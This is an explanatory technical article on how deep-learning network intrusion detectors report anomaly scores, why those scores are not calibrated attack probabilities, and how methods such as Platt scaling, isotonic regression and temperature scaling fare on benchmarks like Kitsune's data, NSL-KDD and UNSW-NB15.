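# Uncertainty and explanation in deep-learning intrusion detectors that output a single anomaly score

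## What an intrusion detector's anomaly score says and leaves out

An intrusion detector is software that watches network traffic or computer activity and raises alerts about possible attacks. Work on these systems began in the early 1980s and soon divided into two approaches that are still in use. A signature detector raises an alert when traffic matches a pattern that a known attack leaves behind, such as a particular string of bytes. An anomaly detector raises an alert when activity departs from a model of normal behaviour, which is usually learned from records of a network or a user. Axelsson described the trade-off in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Signature detectors catch known attacks quickly, but they miss new ones, and somebody has to keep the list of patterns up to date. An anomaly detector can catch an attack that nobody has seen before,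 though a patient attacker may be able to shift its model until the attack counts as normal.

Network intrusion detectors mostly work with flows rather than raw packets. A flow summarizes one network conversation, including its duration, its byte and packet counts, and the addresses and ports at either end. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, lists eleven fields common to most flow records. Research tools often add dozens of computed statistics, such as the average gap between packets. A neural network takes these values for one flow, or for a sequence of flows, and outputs a single anomaly score, which measures how far the input departs from what the detector learned as normal. The operator sets a threshold, and any flow that scores above it triggers an alert.

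Alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews them and responds to attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which junior analysts sort the incoming alerts, a second tier investigates those they pass on, and a third hunts for threats that raised no alert. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained four years of network alerts from the nine-person SOC of a US supercomputing centre. There were between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them related to a successful attack. Hand-written rules produced those alerts, so the figures don't measure how neural detectors perform, but a neural detector's alerts would go into the same queue.

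### Errors, softmax values and probabilities

Neural detectors put out several kinds of number, and it is easy to take one for another.

Many anomaly detectors report a reconstruction error. The network compresses an input *x* and tries to rebuild it, and the score is the distance between *x* and the rebuilt version *x̂*, such as the squared distance ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². A network trained only on benign traffic should rebuild benign traffic well and other traffic badly. Detectors for sequences often use a prediction error instead. The network forecasts the next event, and the score grows with the difference between the forecast and the actual event. Neither score has a natural unit. Rescaling one feature changes every score, and a score of 4 does not mean an attack is twice as likely as it is at a score of 2.

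An operator can set a threshold by scoring benign traffic held out from training and taking, for example, the 99.9th percentile of those scores. About 0.1% of benign flows will then exceed the threshold, provided the traffic stays the same. The analyst wants to know how likely a flow above the threshold is to be an attack, and this false positive rate alone is not enough to work that out.

A classifier learns from examples with labels such as "benign" or "port scan". It computes a raw value *z* for each class, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

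*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The network's outputs look like probabilities, and people often read them that way, but they can be wrong in at least two ways. First, once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by enlarging the raw values behind the outputs, which pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 without making the network more accurate. Second, the outputs always add up to 1 over the classes in the training set, so the network divides the full total among known classes even when an attack is of an unfamiliar type, and it may assign most of that total to "benign".

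A probability of attack is more informative than a raw anomaly score, because 80% of the events that receive a probability of 0.8 should turn out to be attacks. Only a probability can be used directly to decide whether an alert is worth checking; a reconstruction error of 7.3 can't. Suppose checking an alert takes an analyst half an hour, and missing an attack leads to 500 hours of repair that a check would have prevented. Checking then saves time on average whenever the probability of attack exceeds 0.5/500, or 0.1%.

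### What the analyst has to decide

Hiremath, Bhekane and Bagawan (2026), in *PARD-SSM*, criticize deep-learning detectors for providing no calibrated confidence, no stage attribution and no way to see how they work. Each of the three would inform a different decision.

Calibrated confidence helps operators decide whether to look at an alert and whether to let software act on it alone. At the supercomputing centre, a router has automatically blocked some suspect addresses since 2020. Deciding how sure such a system should be before it cuts off a user requires probabilities.

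Stage attribution means assigning an alert to a stage of the kill chain, preferably with a probability for each stage. The kill chain describes an attack as a sequence of stages. Typically the attacker scans for machines and weak points (reconnaissance), breaks in (intrusion), moves between machines inside the network, and then copies data out (exfiltration). Accounts differ on the number of stages and where they divide, and many attacks stop early. The stage matters because doing nothing may be the right response to a scan but is the wrong response to exfiltration.

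Yang and colleagues reconstructed a November 2021 attack in which the attacker entered a server through a misconfigured database and downloaded three files to it within two minutes. The attacker then used the server to scan other machines and guess their passwords. Of roughly 1,100 alerts tied to the incident, 1,069 were for the server's attempts to log in to web services elsewhere. With only 1,069 high scores, an analyst knows that something is odd. If the analyst also knows that the scores come from a machine an attacker already controls, they can isolate it and start looking for how the attacker got in.

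An explanation of what in the data caused an alert helps an analyst decide whether to dismiss it and what to check next. Analysts have a lot of information that no detector has. Many alerts are what they call benign triggers, where the detector correctly matched a suspicious event but the event has a legitimate reason, such as an old version of Java that the organisation has decided to keep using. Yang and colleagues put 49% of their alerts in this class. In *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, security practitioners also attributed most false positives to benign triggers. An analyst who learns that an alert concerns a very large upload at two in the morning can check whether a backup was scheduled for that time.

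Explanations also help the people who maintain the detector. In *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)* (2022), Neupane, Ables and colleagues argue that debugging starts with understanding why a model misclassified a sample. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), for example, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) that had learned to spot botnet traffic in CICIDS2017, a popular benchmark. The infected machines in that simulation failed to reach their controller two times out of three, and nobody could have discovered from the forest's outputs alone that it had learned to recognise failed connections.

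All three absences go back to what the network optimises. A detector that reports a reconstruction error learns by adjusting its parameters θ to make this sum small:

Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *f*θ(*x*ᵢ)‖²

Here every *x*ᵢ is a benign flow and *f*θ is the network. Bayes' theorem shows what is missing for a probability. If π is the share of events that are attacks, then for a score *s*

P(attack | *s*) = π·*p*(*s* | attack) / [π·*p*(*s* | attack) + (1 − π)·*p*(*s* | benign)]

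Benign data allow an estimate of *p*(*s* | benign) and nothing else on the right-hand side. How common attacks are, and how they score, would have to come from somewhere else. The training data also carry no stage labels, so the network has no reason to give a scan and a theft different scores, and it may well give them the same one. (Hiremath and colleagues treat the lack of stages as a property of deep-learning detectors in general; it is a consequence of this kind of training.)

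The score also leaves out why an input was flagged. It is a sum of squared errors, one for each feature, and an operator who kept the separate errors would know more than the total shows. But the network mixes all the features together when it compresses the input, so a strange value in one can spoil the reconstruction of another, and the feature with the largest error need not be the one that caused the high score. The training objective does not require the two to match.

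Training a classifier on labelled attacks fixes some of this, because it learns from examples of attacks and can output an attack type. The type doesn't determine the stage, however, since password guessing can be an attempt to get in or, as with the captured server, something an attacker does afterwards. The classifier's estimate of how common attacks are also comes from the proportion of attacks that the dataset's creators included.

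### How often an alert is an attack

The share of all events that are attacks, before any detector has looked at them, is the base rate. Its effect is larger than most people expect. Take a detector that catches 99% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is to say that one benign event in a thousand triggers an alert. For a million events, with rounding:

| Base rate | Attacks | Attacks detected | False alerts | Share of alerts that are attacks |
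|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| About 1 in 5 | 197,000 | 195,000 | 800 | 99.6% |

The detector is the same in every row, so an alert always multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.99/0.001, or 990. Odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 10, and odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 1.

The bottom row is included because attacks are common in benchmark datasets. About one flow in five in the original CICIDS2017 belongs to an attack, according to the flow counts that Engelen and colleagues list. If a researcher tested this detector on flows in that proportion, almost every alert would be genuine. On a network with one attack per 10,000 events, ten out of eleven alerts from the same detector would be false.

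Softmax values have the same problem. Goldschmidt and Chudá recommend training a classifier on roughly equal amounts of benign and malicious traffic, which is sensible if the aim is to learn what rare attacks look like. Suppose the classifier is perfectly calibrated on its training data, so that 99% of the flows it scores 0.99 are attacks when half of all flows are. On a network where one flow in 10,000 is an attack, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 1%. An operator who knows both base rates can correct for the difference, but the base rate on a live network is usually a guess.

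Axelsson's even harsher scenario assumed a small installation that writes a million audit records a day and has two intrusions a day, each producing ten records, for a base rate of 1 in 50,000. Even with perfect detection, the false-positive rate had to fall to 0.001% before two-thirds of alerts were genuine; at 0.1%, only about 2% were. At the lower false-positive rate, cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% reduced the share of genuine alerts only from 66% to 58%. The false-positive rate is therefore what limits a detector, and Ndichu and colleagues still count it among the main causes of alert fatigue, in which analysts start skimming or suppressing alerts because so few of them matter.

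The probability that an alert is an attack also depends on what counts as an attack. The 0.01% that Yang and colleagues report is a share of alerts, so it belongs with the last column of the table rather than the first, and it covers only attacks that did damage. At least another 27% of the alerts came from failed attempts. An alert at that centre therefore had a one in ten thousand chance of being an attack if only damaging attacks count, and a better than one in four chance if failed attempts count too. A detector that outputs a probability needs to come with a definition of the event it refers to.

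### Checking stated probabilities

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that 80% of events given 0.8 are attacks. Nobody can check it on a single alert. The usual procedure is to sort predictions into groups with similar stated probabilities and compare each group's average with the share of attacks in it. Here are ten made-up predictions:

| Stated probability of attack | Events | Attacks | Observed frequency | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
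|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.65 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.80 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size. It ranges from 0 (best) to 1. In the example, it is (5/10 × 0.3) + (5/10 × 0.0) = 0.15. For classifiers with several classes, researchers commonly use the largest softmax value as the confidence and compare it with the share of correct answers; the arithmetic is the same. ECE depends somewhat on the number of groups chosen, so small differences between papers are hard to interpret.

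The Brier score does not require grouping events. It is the mean of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. Among the events that received 0.9, the three attacks contribute 0.01 each and the two benign events 0.81 each, which gives the 1.65 in the table. The total over all ten events is 2.45, so the Brier score is 2.45/10 = 0.245.

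Both ECE and the Brier score are worth having, because a detector can have an ECE of 0 and still be useless. If the detector gave 0.6 instead of 0.9, its ECE would fall to 0 and its Brier score would improve to 0.20. A detector that gave every event 0.4, the overall share of attacks, would also have an ECE of 0, but an analyst could not use its scores to tell one event from another. Its Brier score would be worse, at 0.24. The Brier score can also mislead on realistic traffic, where attacks are rare. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that always gives 0.0001 has a nearly perfect Brier score of about 0.0001, even though it finds no attacks.

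### Kinds of uncertainty, and data that change

A detector's output can be uncertain for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, so more training data of the same kind will not reduce it. For example, a nightly backup and a theft of files may produce identical flow records, with the same duration, byte count and port. If the detector receives only those records, the best possible score for both lies somewhere between "attack" and "benign". Richer records might separate the two.

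Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and is usually high for unfamiliar inputs, such as traffic using a protocol that first appeared on the network last week. More data of the right sort would help, and until it is available the alert should probably go to a person. A single score does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A softmax value of 0.5 doesn't either, because it can come from a flow that resembles both classes or from one that resembles neither.

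Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, is common in network traffic. Goldschmidt and Chudá attribute it to new devices and applications, daily and weekly rhythms, differences between networks, and attackers who change their methods in response to detectors. The definition of benign traffic can also change while the traffic stays the same. Shift harms calibration as well as accuracy, because calibration depends on both the detector and the events it scores. As the softmax example above showed, a change in the base rate alone is enough to make a detector's scores miscalibrated.

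### The benchmark datasets

Researchers test many of these detectors on NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017, public datasets of simulated traffic with well-documented faults. NSL-KDD has about 148,000 records and is a cleaned-up version of an older set full of duplicates. Its traffic dates from 1998, and UNB, the Canadian university that published it, warned that it "may not be a perfect representative of existing real networks". UNSW-NB15 dates from 2015. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CIC UNSW-NB15 Augmented Dataset*, the makers of UNSW-NB15 used a commercial traffic generator and captured 100 gigabytes in two days, with nine categories of attack. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) used the protocol and the packets' time-to-live counters, which have little to do with how the attacks work, to tell its benign flows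 from its malicious ones with 98% accuracy. They also found that several of its attack categories overlap heavily. CICIDS2017 covers five working days on a small test network and has about three million flows. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) still ranks it among the most used benchmarks. Flood and colleagues found that its denial-of-service attacks all hit the same web page. Engelen and colleagues traced 25.9% of its records to a mistake about how connections close, which split off the end of a connection as a separate flow. They also found attack labels on connections that carried no attack, because the dataset's makers had labelled traffic by address and time of day. They rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that even the corrected versions divide traffic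 into flows differently from the meters on real networks.

These faults are easy to miss if you look only at overall accuracy. The random forest that Engelen and colleagues trained had an overall accuracy of 0.99 both before and after the corrections, but its F1 score for botnet traffic (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alerts, where 1 is best) rose from 0.60 to 0.99. Labels matter even more when measuring calibration, because the observed frequency in each group is a count of labels. A detector that correctly gives a low probability to an empty connection mislabelled "attack" is penalized for it.

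## Kitsune: a detector that reports one reconstruction error

*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman et al., 2018) described an intrusion detector small enough to run on a cheap router. Most neural detectors of the time were classifiers, which need labelled attacks and a powerful computer for training. Kitsune learns from unlabelled traffic and discards each packet after processing it once. It became one of the best-known neural detectors, and many detectors published in 2025 and 2026 still score traffic by reconstruction error.

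### One packet's path through the detector

Kitsune scores every packet rather than every flow. A packet is hard to judge on its own, because a request to open a connection may be routine or may be one of millions in a flood. Kitsune therefore describes each packet by 115 statistics on the sizes and number of recent packets and the gaps between them. It computes 23 statistics over each of five time windows, which range from a tenth of a second to a minute. When a surveillance camera sends a packet, some of the statistics cover everything the camera has sent, and others cover only its traffic with one address or port. Kitsune ignores the contents of the packets.

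Storing a minute of packets for every conversation would take too much memory. For each stream of values, such as the sizes of the camera's packets, Kitsune keeps a count *w*, a sum *LS* and a sum of squares *SS*. When a new value *x* arrives *t* seconds after the last one, Kitsune shrinks the old totals and adds the new value:

*w* ← 2^(−λ*t*)·*w* + 1  *LS* ← 2^(−λ*t*)·*LS* + *x*  *SS* ← 2^(−λ*t*)·*SS* + *x*²

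The mean is then *LS*/*w* and the variance is *SS*/*w* − (*LS*/*w*)². The constant λ sets how fast a packet's weight decays. At λ = 1, the weight halves every second.

During training, Kitsune measures how strongly the 115 statistics correlate and puts those that move together into groups, up to a maximum size that the operator chooses. Each group gets its own small autoencoder, a network that learns to output a copy of its input. Copying would be trivial if every value had its own path through the network, so the middle layer is narrower than the input; in Kitsune it has about three-quarters as many neurons. The network has to exploit regularities to make do with fewer numbers. If the camera's packet rate and bandwidth always rise together, for instance, one number can stand for both, and the network will make errors on traffic that breaks the pattern. Kitsune scales each statistic so that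 its training values run from 0 to 1, and computes the root-mean-square error (RMSE) for each group of *n* statistics:

RMSE = √[(1/*n*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²]

A final autoencoder takes these errors, one for each group, as input and tries to reconstruct them. Its own RMSE is the anomaly score. This step lets Kitsune learn which errors normally occur together. If two groups' errors always rose together in training, a packet that raises only one of them is unusual, even if that error is small.

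Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on nine recorded attacks, eight of them on a network of surveillance cameras. They usually trained it on the first million packets of a recording, which took between 8 and 34 minutes to arrive. This traffic has to be free of attacks, because Kitsune will treat an intruder who is already on the network as normal.

### Setting the threshold

With the simplest threshold, Kitsune raises an alert when a score reaches φ·β, where φ is the highest score in training and β is a sensitivity setting of at least 1. A single odd packet in the training traffic can therefore set the threshold for all later traffic. In the basic procedure Mirsky and colleagues describe, φ even includes scores from the first few packets, when the network has learned almost nothing. They also suggest fitting a log-normal distribution to the training scores and raising an alert when a new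 score would be very improbable under it.

The Kitsune paper sets thresholds on the test traffic itself, so that the false-positive rate is 0 or 0.001, and counts the attacks that Kitsune detects. This fairly measures how well the scores separate attacks from benign packets, but an operator has to choose a threshold before the attack happens.

### What the single error leaves out

Squaring and averaging the errors removes their signs and the names of the statistics they belong to. In this invented example, one autoencoder handles four statistics:

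| Statistic | Error for packet A | Error for packet B |
|---|---|---|
| Packet rate | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Mean packet size | 0 | +0.3 |
| Variation in packet size | 0 | +0.3 |
| Variation in gaps between packets | 0 | −0.3 |
| Sum of squared errors | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| RMSE | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Packet A might belong to a flood of requests, and packet B to a camera that has just switched to a different video format. Both produce an error of 0.30 in one feature group, and if their errors in the other groups also match, the final autoencoder gives them the same anomaly score.

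The final autoencoder can also give the same score whichever group was unusual. Suppose there are three groups whose errors are usually 0.1 each, so the final autoencoder rebuilds each error as 0.1. A packet with errors of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 then scores √(0.4²/3), or about 0.23, and so does a packet with errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. Kitsune logs the packet's details with the alert but discards the 115 statistics, so an analyst can see which packet scored highly but not what was strange about it.

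A low score can also be misleading, because an autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct inputs that are far from its training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) demonstrates this. In its simplest example, two features are always equal in normal data, so every point lies on a diagonal line. A network with one middle neuron learns the line and can then reconstruct the point (1000, 1000) without error, even if no training value exceeded 1. Kitsune is partly protected because its output neurons cannot produce a value above 1, the top of the training range. But an attack whose statistics stay within that range could still get a low score.

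### Why a rare score is not a probability of attack

Suppose an operator fits a log-normal distribution to Kitsune's benign scores and finds that only one benign packet in 10,000 should score as high as the packet in question. That is the chance of such a score given benign traffic, and it does not make the packet 99.99% likely to be an attack. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack given the score also depends on the base rate of attacks and on how often attack packets score this high, and the fit supplies neither. Even if the operator knew that the base rate was 1 in 10,000, the answer would still depend on how attacks score. If 90% of attack packets score this high, the odds of an attack are (1/9,999) × (0.9/0.0001), or about 0.9 to 1, a probability of 47%. If the attacker is careful and only 1% of attack packets score this high, the probability is about 1%, even with the same benign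 traffic.

The word "calibration" also causes confusion. *Merlion* (2021), a software library for detecting anomalies in time series, uses it for a step that converts raw scores into *z*-scores according to how often scores of each size occur. A *z*-score beyond 3 in either direction then marks roughly the most extreme 0.3% of scores. This makes different detectors easier to compare, but it doesn't produce probabilities of attack. Conformal prediction can guarantee such tail frequencies, but those frequencies still describe only benign traffic.

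### Attempts to convert scores into probabilities

Several methods are meant to recover the missing terms from the scores themselves. Most were designed for outlier detection in general, and each requires an assumption about the share of anomalies.

Gao and Tan (2006) proposed two ways to convert outlier scores into probabilities in *Converting Output Scores from Outlier Detection Algorithms into Probability Estimates*. The first fits a logistic curve, P(outlier | *s*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*As* − *B*)). Fitting *A* and *B* normally requires labels, so the method estimates them. It labels an event an outlier if the current curve gives it a probability above 0.5, refits the curve to those labels, and repeats. The estimated share of outliers is the share of events that end up above 0.5. The second method assumes that the scores of normal events follow an exponential distribution and those of outliers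 a Gaussian. It estimates both distributions and the share of outliers α, then applies Bayes' rule with α as the base rate.

The mixture at least includes every term in the rule. But it treats the high-scoring group as the anomalies, and on a network that group may consist largely of backups and software updates. Outliers made up 3% to 9% of Gao and Tan's six main test datasets, but if one packet in 10,000 is an attack, there may be too few attack scores to determine a second curve. Even on their own datasets, Gao and Tan's estimated probabilities were far from the observed frequencies until the researchers supplied labels for a tenth of the examples.

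Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues (2011), in *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores*, pointed out that the same score can mark an outlier in one dataset and an ordinary event in another. Their work is the origin of Gaussian scaling, which uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the scores:

probability = max(0, erf[(*s* − μ)/(σ√2)])

The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1, so a score at or below the mean gets 0, a score one standard deviation above it gets 0.68, and a score two above gets 0.95. The formula doesn't account for the share of events that are anomalies. If the scores follow a bell curve and there are no attacks, about 2.5% of events, or 25,000 in a million, will still get a "probability" above 0.95.

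When there are many outliers, their high scores pull up both the mean and the standard deviation, so the outliers receive probabilities that are too low. *Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores* (Röchner, Marques and colleagues, 2024) replaces the mean and standard deviation with estimates that extreme values barely affect, such as the median. This works only if outliers are a small minority. One variant drops the top 10% of scores when computing the mean, assuming that outliers usually make up less than that. Across 231 sets of scores, the robust versions had better Brier scores for outliers than the original formula, but worse calibration for them.

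In *Quantifying the Confidence of Anomaly Detectors in Their Example-Wise Predictions*, Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis (2020) estimated how likely a detector would be to give the same verdict if it had learned from a different sample of data. Their method, ExCeeD, takes the share of anomalies in the training data as an input. They tested it by retraining detectors 1,000 times on random parts of the data and counting how often each verdict stayed the same. ExCeeD predicted these frequencies better than each of eight alternatives in at least 52 of 63 experiments.

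ExCeeD also covers training data with no anomalies, where the threshold is the highest training score, as in Kitsune with β = 1. Suppose a new packet scores higher than all *n* training packets. ExCeeD puts the chance that another benign packet would score no higher at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With a fresh training sample the alert would recur only if all *n* packets stayed below the new score, which has probability

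[(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)]ⁿ → 1/*e* ≈ 0.37

So the estimated chance of getting the same alert after retraining is only 37%, however much training data there is. Because the method uses only the score's rank, the estimate is the same whether the score is slightly above the old maximum or a hundred times higher. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (Perini and Davis, 2023) later used this measure to let a detector withhold a verdict when the verdict is unstable. That could be useful in a SOC, although a detector can give very stable verdicts that are wrong.

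### Later tests of Kitsune

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with the boxplot method, a textbook way of finding outliers. They used one of Kitsune's original recordings, in which the Mirai botnet infects a camera on a small wireless network. Their boxplot detector counts packets in a sliding ten-second window and raises an alert when the count falls outside the range *Q*₁ − 1.5·IQR to *Q*₃ + 1.5·IQR, where *Q*₁ and *Q*₃ are the quartiles of the counts in clean traffic and IQR is the distance between them. At a false-positive rate of 0.001, the boxplot method detected 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune detected 88.2%.

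The boxplot did well because the attack is conspicuous. After 74 minutes, the packet rate changes sharply and all benign activity seems to stop. This recording can't justify using 115 statistics and an ensemble of neural networks, because one statistic does better. Arp and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that a boxplot would catch Mirai on a real network, or that Kitsune fails on other attacks.

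Another fault in the recordings is that each type of attack has its own session, so timestamps can reveal the type of attack. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a classifier trained on the Kitsune data using only ports, addresses and timestamps. It reached an F1 score of 0.984 by learning which session each flow came from. Without the timestamp, the score fell to 0.662. Kitsune itself doesn't use absolute time as a feature, so the leak casts doubt on classifiers trained on its data rather than on Kitsune's own results.

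Hesford, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Expectations Versus Reality*, ran Kitsune with its default settings on five datasets. Precision is the share of alerts that are attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that trigger an alert:

| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratosphere IoT | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.948 |
| Mirai (Kitsune's own) | 1.000 | 0.879 | 0.935 |
| BoT-IoT | 0.815 | 0.861 | 0.838 |
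| UNSW-NB15 | 0.022 | 0.214 | 0.040 |
| CICIDS2017 | 0.011 | 0.975 | 0.022 |

On CICIDS2017, about 99% of the alerts were false, and the reported accuracy of 0.554 implies that Kitsune flagged about 45% of the benign traffic. The test design may partly explain these results. Hesford and colleagues randomly sampled the larger datasets, which alters the packet rates and gaps that Kitsune measures, and some datasets had no clean benign period to train on.

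High scores in this comparison can be as misleading as low ones. One neural classifier had a recall of 1 on every dataset and a precision equal to its accuracy. This is possible only if a classifier makes no errors or flags everything, and this one made many errors, so it must have flagged everything. On the Mirai data, where about 91% of the test traffic was malicious, this gave it an F1 score of 0.951, higher than Kitsune's.

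### What newer autoencoder detectors output

Some later work, such as *Hypervisor-based Double Extortion Ransomware Detection Method Using Kitsune Network Features* (2025), keeps Kitsune's statistics but drops its neural networks. Autoencoder detectors remain common, however, and they still usually output a reconstruction error and a yes-or-no decision. Miranda, da Cruz and Loiola (2025) note in *Determinação Automática de Limiar de Detecção de Ataques em Redes de Computadores* that detection depends directly on the threshold that turns the error into a decision, but that there is no standard way to choose it.

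A common threshold is the 95th percentile of the reconstruction errors. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) computes it from normal training data, and *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) from a validation set. As long as benign traffic stays the same, this threshold flags 50,000 of every million benign events. In *Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT* (2026), which describes a detector for battlefield networks, it flagged 18,735 of 374,695 samples, which is 5% by construction. The paper therefore replaced it with a clustering algorithm that splits the errors into a low group and a high group. Clustering adapts to changing traffic, but because the algorithm always produces two groups, it will put some errors in the high group even on a day without attacks.

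*Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026), a study of electrical substations, instead picks the threshold that best balances detections against false positives on validation data, which must include labelled attacks. It advises operators to reset the threshold on their own normal traffic before relying on it.

*FALCON-C* (2026), which describes a detector for connected vehicles, interprets a low reconstruction error as confidence that a flow is benign. Most benign flows had errors below 0.5, and the paper concludes that any flow below 0.5 is benign "with high confidence". But the evaluation included only a limited number of benign flows that the network had not seen in training, and most of the malicious flows fell in the cluster with the smallest errors.

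## Calibrated probabilities tested on attacks missing from training

Converting outlier scores into probabilities without labels requires guessing how common attacks are. An operator with labelled examples of attacks and benign traffic can instead adjust a detector's outputs to agree with the labels. This adjustment, known as recalibration, leaves the detector itself unchanged. However, it relies on past events, and the attacks an operator worries about most may be ones nobody has labelled yet.

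### Three methods of recalibration

Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw values *z*ₖ by the same positive number *T* before applying softmax:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

An optimiser picks the *T* that makes the true labels of a held-out sample as probable as possible. Deep networks tend to be overconfident, so *T* is usually above 1 (*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, 2024), which pulls the probabilities closer together. Suppose a flow gets raw values of 4 for "benign" and 1 for "attack". Softmax gives it a 0.05 probability of attack, and *T* = 2 raises this to 0.18. An operator who investigates every flow above 0.1 would now investigate this one. But no temperature can raise the probability above 0.5, because dividing the raw values by *T* keeps the classes in the same order. Temperature scaling therefore doesn't change the most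 probable class or the accuracy.

Platt scaling passes the raw value through a logistic curve with two adjustable numbers:

*q* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*az* + *b*)))

In a two-class detector, *z* is the logarithm of the odds of an attack. Platt scaling fits its curve to real labels, whereas Gao and Tan fitted the same kind of curve to guessed ones. Unlike a temperature, the constant *b* can raise or lower every probability at once, so it is the right correction when only the base rate has changed. For the classifier described earlier, which trained on equal amounts of attack and benign traffic, setting *a* = 1 and *b* = ln(1/9,999), or about −9.2, changes a stated probability of 0.99 to about 0.01, the correct value when one flow in 10,000 is an attack.

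Isotonic regression does not assume any particular curve. It looks for the function *f* that minimises

Σᵢ (*f*(*p*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)²

where *p*ᵢ is the detector's probability for event *i* and *y*ᵢ is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. The only restriction is that *f* must never decrease, and the result looks like a staircase. Suppose four events have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and turn out to be benign, attack, benign and attack. The middle two are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression merges them and maps both to 0.5. It maps the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1. The example also shows the method's weakness with small samples, since those two certainties rest on one event each.

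With more than two classes, Platt scaling and isotonic regression fit a separate map for each class against all the others, then rescale the results to add up to 1. This can change which class has the highest probability, so it can change accuracy and recall.

All three methods need labelled examples that the detector did not train on. Temperature scaling fits one parameter and Platt scaling fits two per class, while isotonic regression can fit many steps. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that one parameter was often enough. For a 110-layer image classifier, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.165 to 0.013, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.050. A method that fits a full matrix of parameters raised it to 0.255 because it had far too many parameters for the held-out sample. *LiST* (2026) still describes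 temperature scaling as the most widely adopted method and gives the same warning about extensions with more parameters. But Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, held-out and test data come from the same distribution, and a new kind of attack breaks that assumption.

Recalibration also cannot add information that the score lacks. In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) adapted Kitsune to flow records and applied Platt scaling to its scores on UNSW-NB15. The resulting probabilities were well calibrated, with an ECE of only 0.037, but they would give an operator little help in choosing which flows to investigate. Their AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign event, was 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

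### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

*When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* (Alalawi, 2026) tested whether detectors stay calibrated when the attacks change. It used logistic regression, a random forest of 100 trees, and XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones. None of these is a deep network, but all three are common in intrusion detection and, like neural classifiers, output class probabilities.

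Each classifier trained on 60% of a benchmark's training file. Another 20% served for recalibration, and the last 20% was the test of familiar traffic. The benchmark's official test file then served as the unfamiliar traffic. In NSL-KDD, that file contains 17 types of attack that never appear in training, although they belong to the same four broad classes as the training attacks. In UNSW-NB15, the training and test files have the same nine categories of attack. Alalawi also set aside a quarter of each official test file as labelled data for recalibration, and measured the results on the other three-quarters. The table gives the ECE for the predicted class, averaged over three runs:

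| Dataset and classifier | Familiar traffic | Official test file | Test file, after temperature scaling on familiar traffic | Test file, after isotonic regression on new traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, logistic regression | 0.007 | 0.209 | 0.211 | 0.058 |
| NSL-KDD, random forest | 0.006 | 0.170 | 0.205 | 0.064 |
| NSL-KDD, XGBoost | 0.000 | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.042 |
| UNSW-NB15, logistic regression | 0.012 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.013 |
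| UNSW-NB15, random forest | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.009 |

All of these classifiers appear well calibrated on familiar traffic, but on NSL-KDD's official test file their confidence is wrong by about 20 percentage points on average. On UNSW-NB15, the error stays between 2.5 and 6.8 percentage points, and it falls slightly for the random forest.

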